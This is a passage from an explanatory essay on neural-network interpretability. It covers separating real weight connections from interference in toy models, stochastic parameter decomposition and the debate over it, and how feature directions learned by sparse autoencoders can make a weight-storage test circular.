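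Olah and colleagues trained two copies of their simplest toy model, which has 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random seeds. The real connections were strongly positive in both copies, while the interference weights were independent between copies. With longer training, the interference became more regular but still didn't match between the copies. Repeating the training can therefore separate real connections from interference without a theory of what the features mean, if one can match the features between runs.

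Size doesn't separate real weights from interference weights even in some toy models. In a harder toy model, Olah and colleagues put a sparse circuit connecting 128 features into 16 dimensions, and the two kinds of weights overlapped widely in size. In the Hebbian example, if one association had a strength of 0.3 instead of 1, about 1.3 million interference weights would typically be larger than its weight.

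The largest by-products can also reflect the data. Olah and colleagues used two groups of features that were never active together. The connections between the groups varied more than those within each group, and some were very negative. Such connections do little harm because the features they link are never active at the same time.

Measuring all the connections in a large model takes a lot of compute, since 10 million features would mean 100 trillion possible connections between two layers. Olah and colleagues tested signs of a real connection that take less compute to measure, such as how often it has an effect and how large that effect is on average. Using some of these signs, they found many of the connections that mattered most to the loss, but only in toy models where the answer was known.

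### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition doesn't require a list of features. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced one version, which writes each weight matrix as a sum of outer products. The number of these components can exceed the matrix's rank. For each input, a small auxiliary network estimates how important each component is. Training scales down the unimportant components by random amounts and requires the network's output to stay nearly the same. A penalty keeps the number of important components low.

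In a toy model with five features in two dimensions, the weight matrix has rank 2, so a singular value decomposition gives at most two components. Stochastic parameter decomposition recovers five, one for each feature. The matrix alone doesn't determine these five, but when inputs are sparse, the method favours the split in which each input needs only a few components. The paper on this method reports that it is less sensitive to its settings than its predecessor, attribution-based parameter decomposition, and identifies the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately.

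Researchers disagree about whether weights should be divided into a sum of components. Olah and colleagues originally assumed so but now think this may often be wrong. In their example, two features share one dimension in opposite directions, and both need to be doubled. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding a weight of 2 for each feature would give 4. A supporter of parameter decomposition could call the shared weight a single component, but Olah and colleagues reply that in less symmetrical arrangements the features share their weights only partly, and combining them may be closer to taking a maximum than a sum. Their objection is to parameter decomposition in general, and it applies to the stochastic version because its components must add up to the original weights.

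Interference could also make the method's results hard to interpret. In the Hebbian matrix with 13,200 associations, an input produces its stored output, of length 1, plus interference of length about 3.6. Switching off every component except the one for that input would keep the stored output and make it easier to identify, but would change the layer's total output almost completely. The number of components the method finds may therefore depend on how closely the simplified network has to match the original. The method's success on five features in two dimensions doesn't show how it would handle thousands of equally strong associations.

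### When the features come from the same network

The stored-pair score is convincing only if researchers find the feature directions independently of the matrix they are testing. But they often get the directions from sparse autoencoders trained on the network's activations, which depend on its weights.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that the activations of transformers with randomised weights appeared sparse and interpretable, as those of trained transformers do. One possible explanation is that the input data are already in superposition and random layers preserve it. If the activations before a layer are sums of a few feature directions, multiplying them by any matrix W gives sums of the transformed directions, with the same sparse pattern of activity. The paper also found some evidence that networks can amplify or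 introduce superposition, but did not determine which effect matters more.

This can make the stored-pair test circular. Suppose W is a 1,000 × 1,000 Gaussian matrix with entries of variance 1/1,000, and an autoencoder correctly identifies an input feature uᵢ and its output direction, which is Wuᵢ rescaled to unit length. The score for this pair is the length of Wuᵢ, which is about 1. A direction chosen independently of W would typically score about 0.03. The noise matrix therefore passes by more than 30 standard deviations because the output direction was calculated from W. This is a larger margin than that of a pair actually stored in the Hebbian example.

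To reduce the circularity, a researcher can take the output directions from the token dictionary if the layer writes directly to the network's predictions. A researcher can also randomise the weights, train new autoencoders on the resulting activations, and compare the scores with those of the trained network. Reusing the old feature directions would make the control unfair, because the randomised network's scores would fall even if the trained network's scores were high only by construction.
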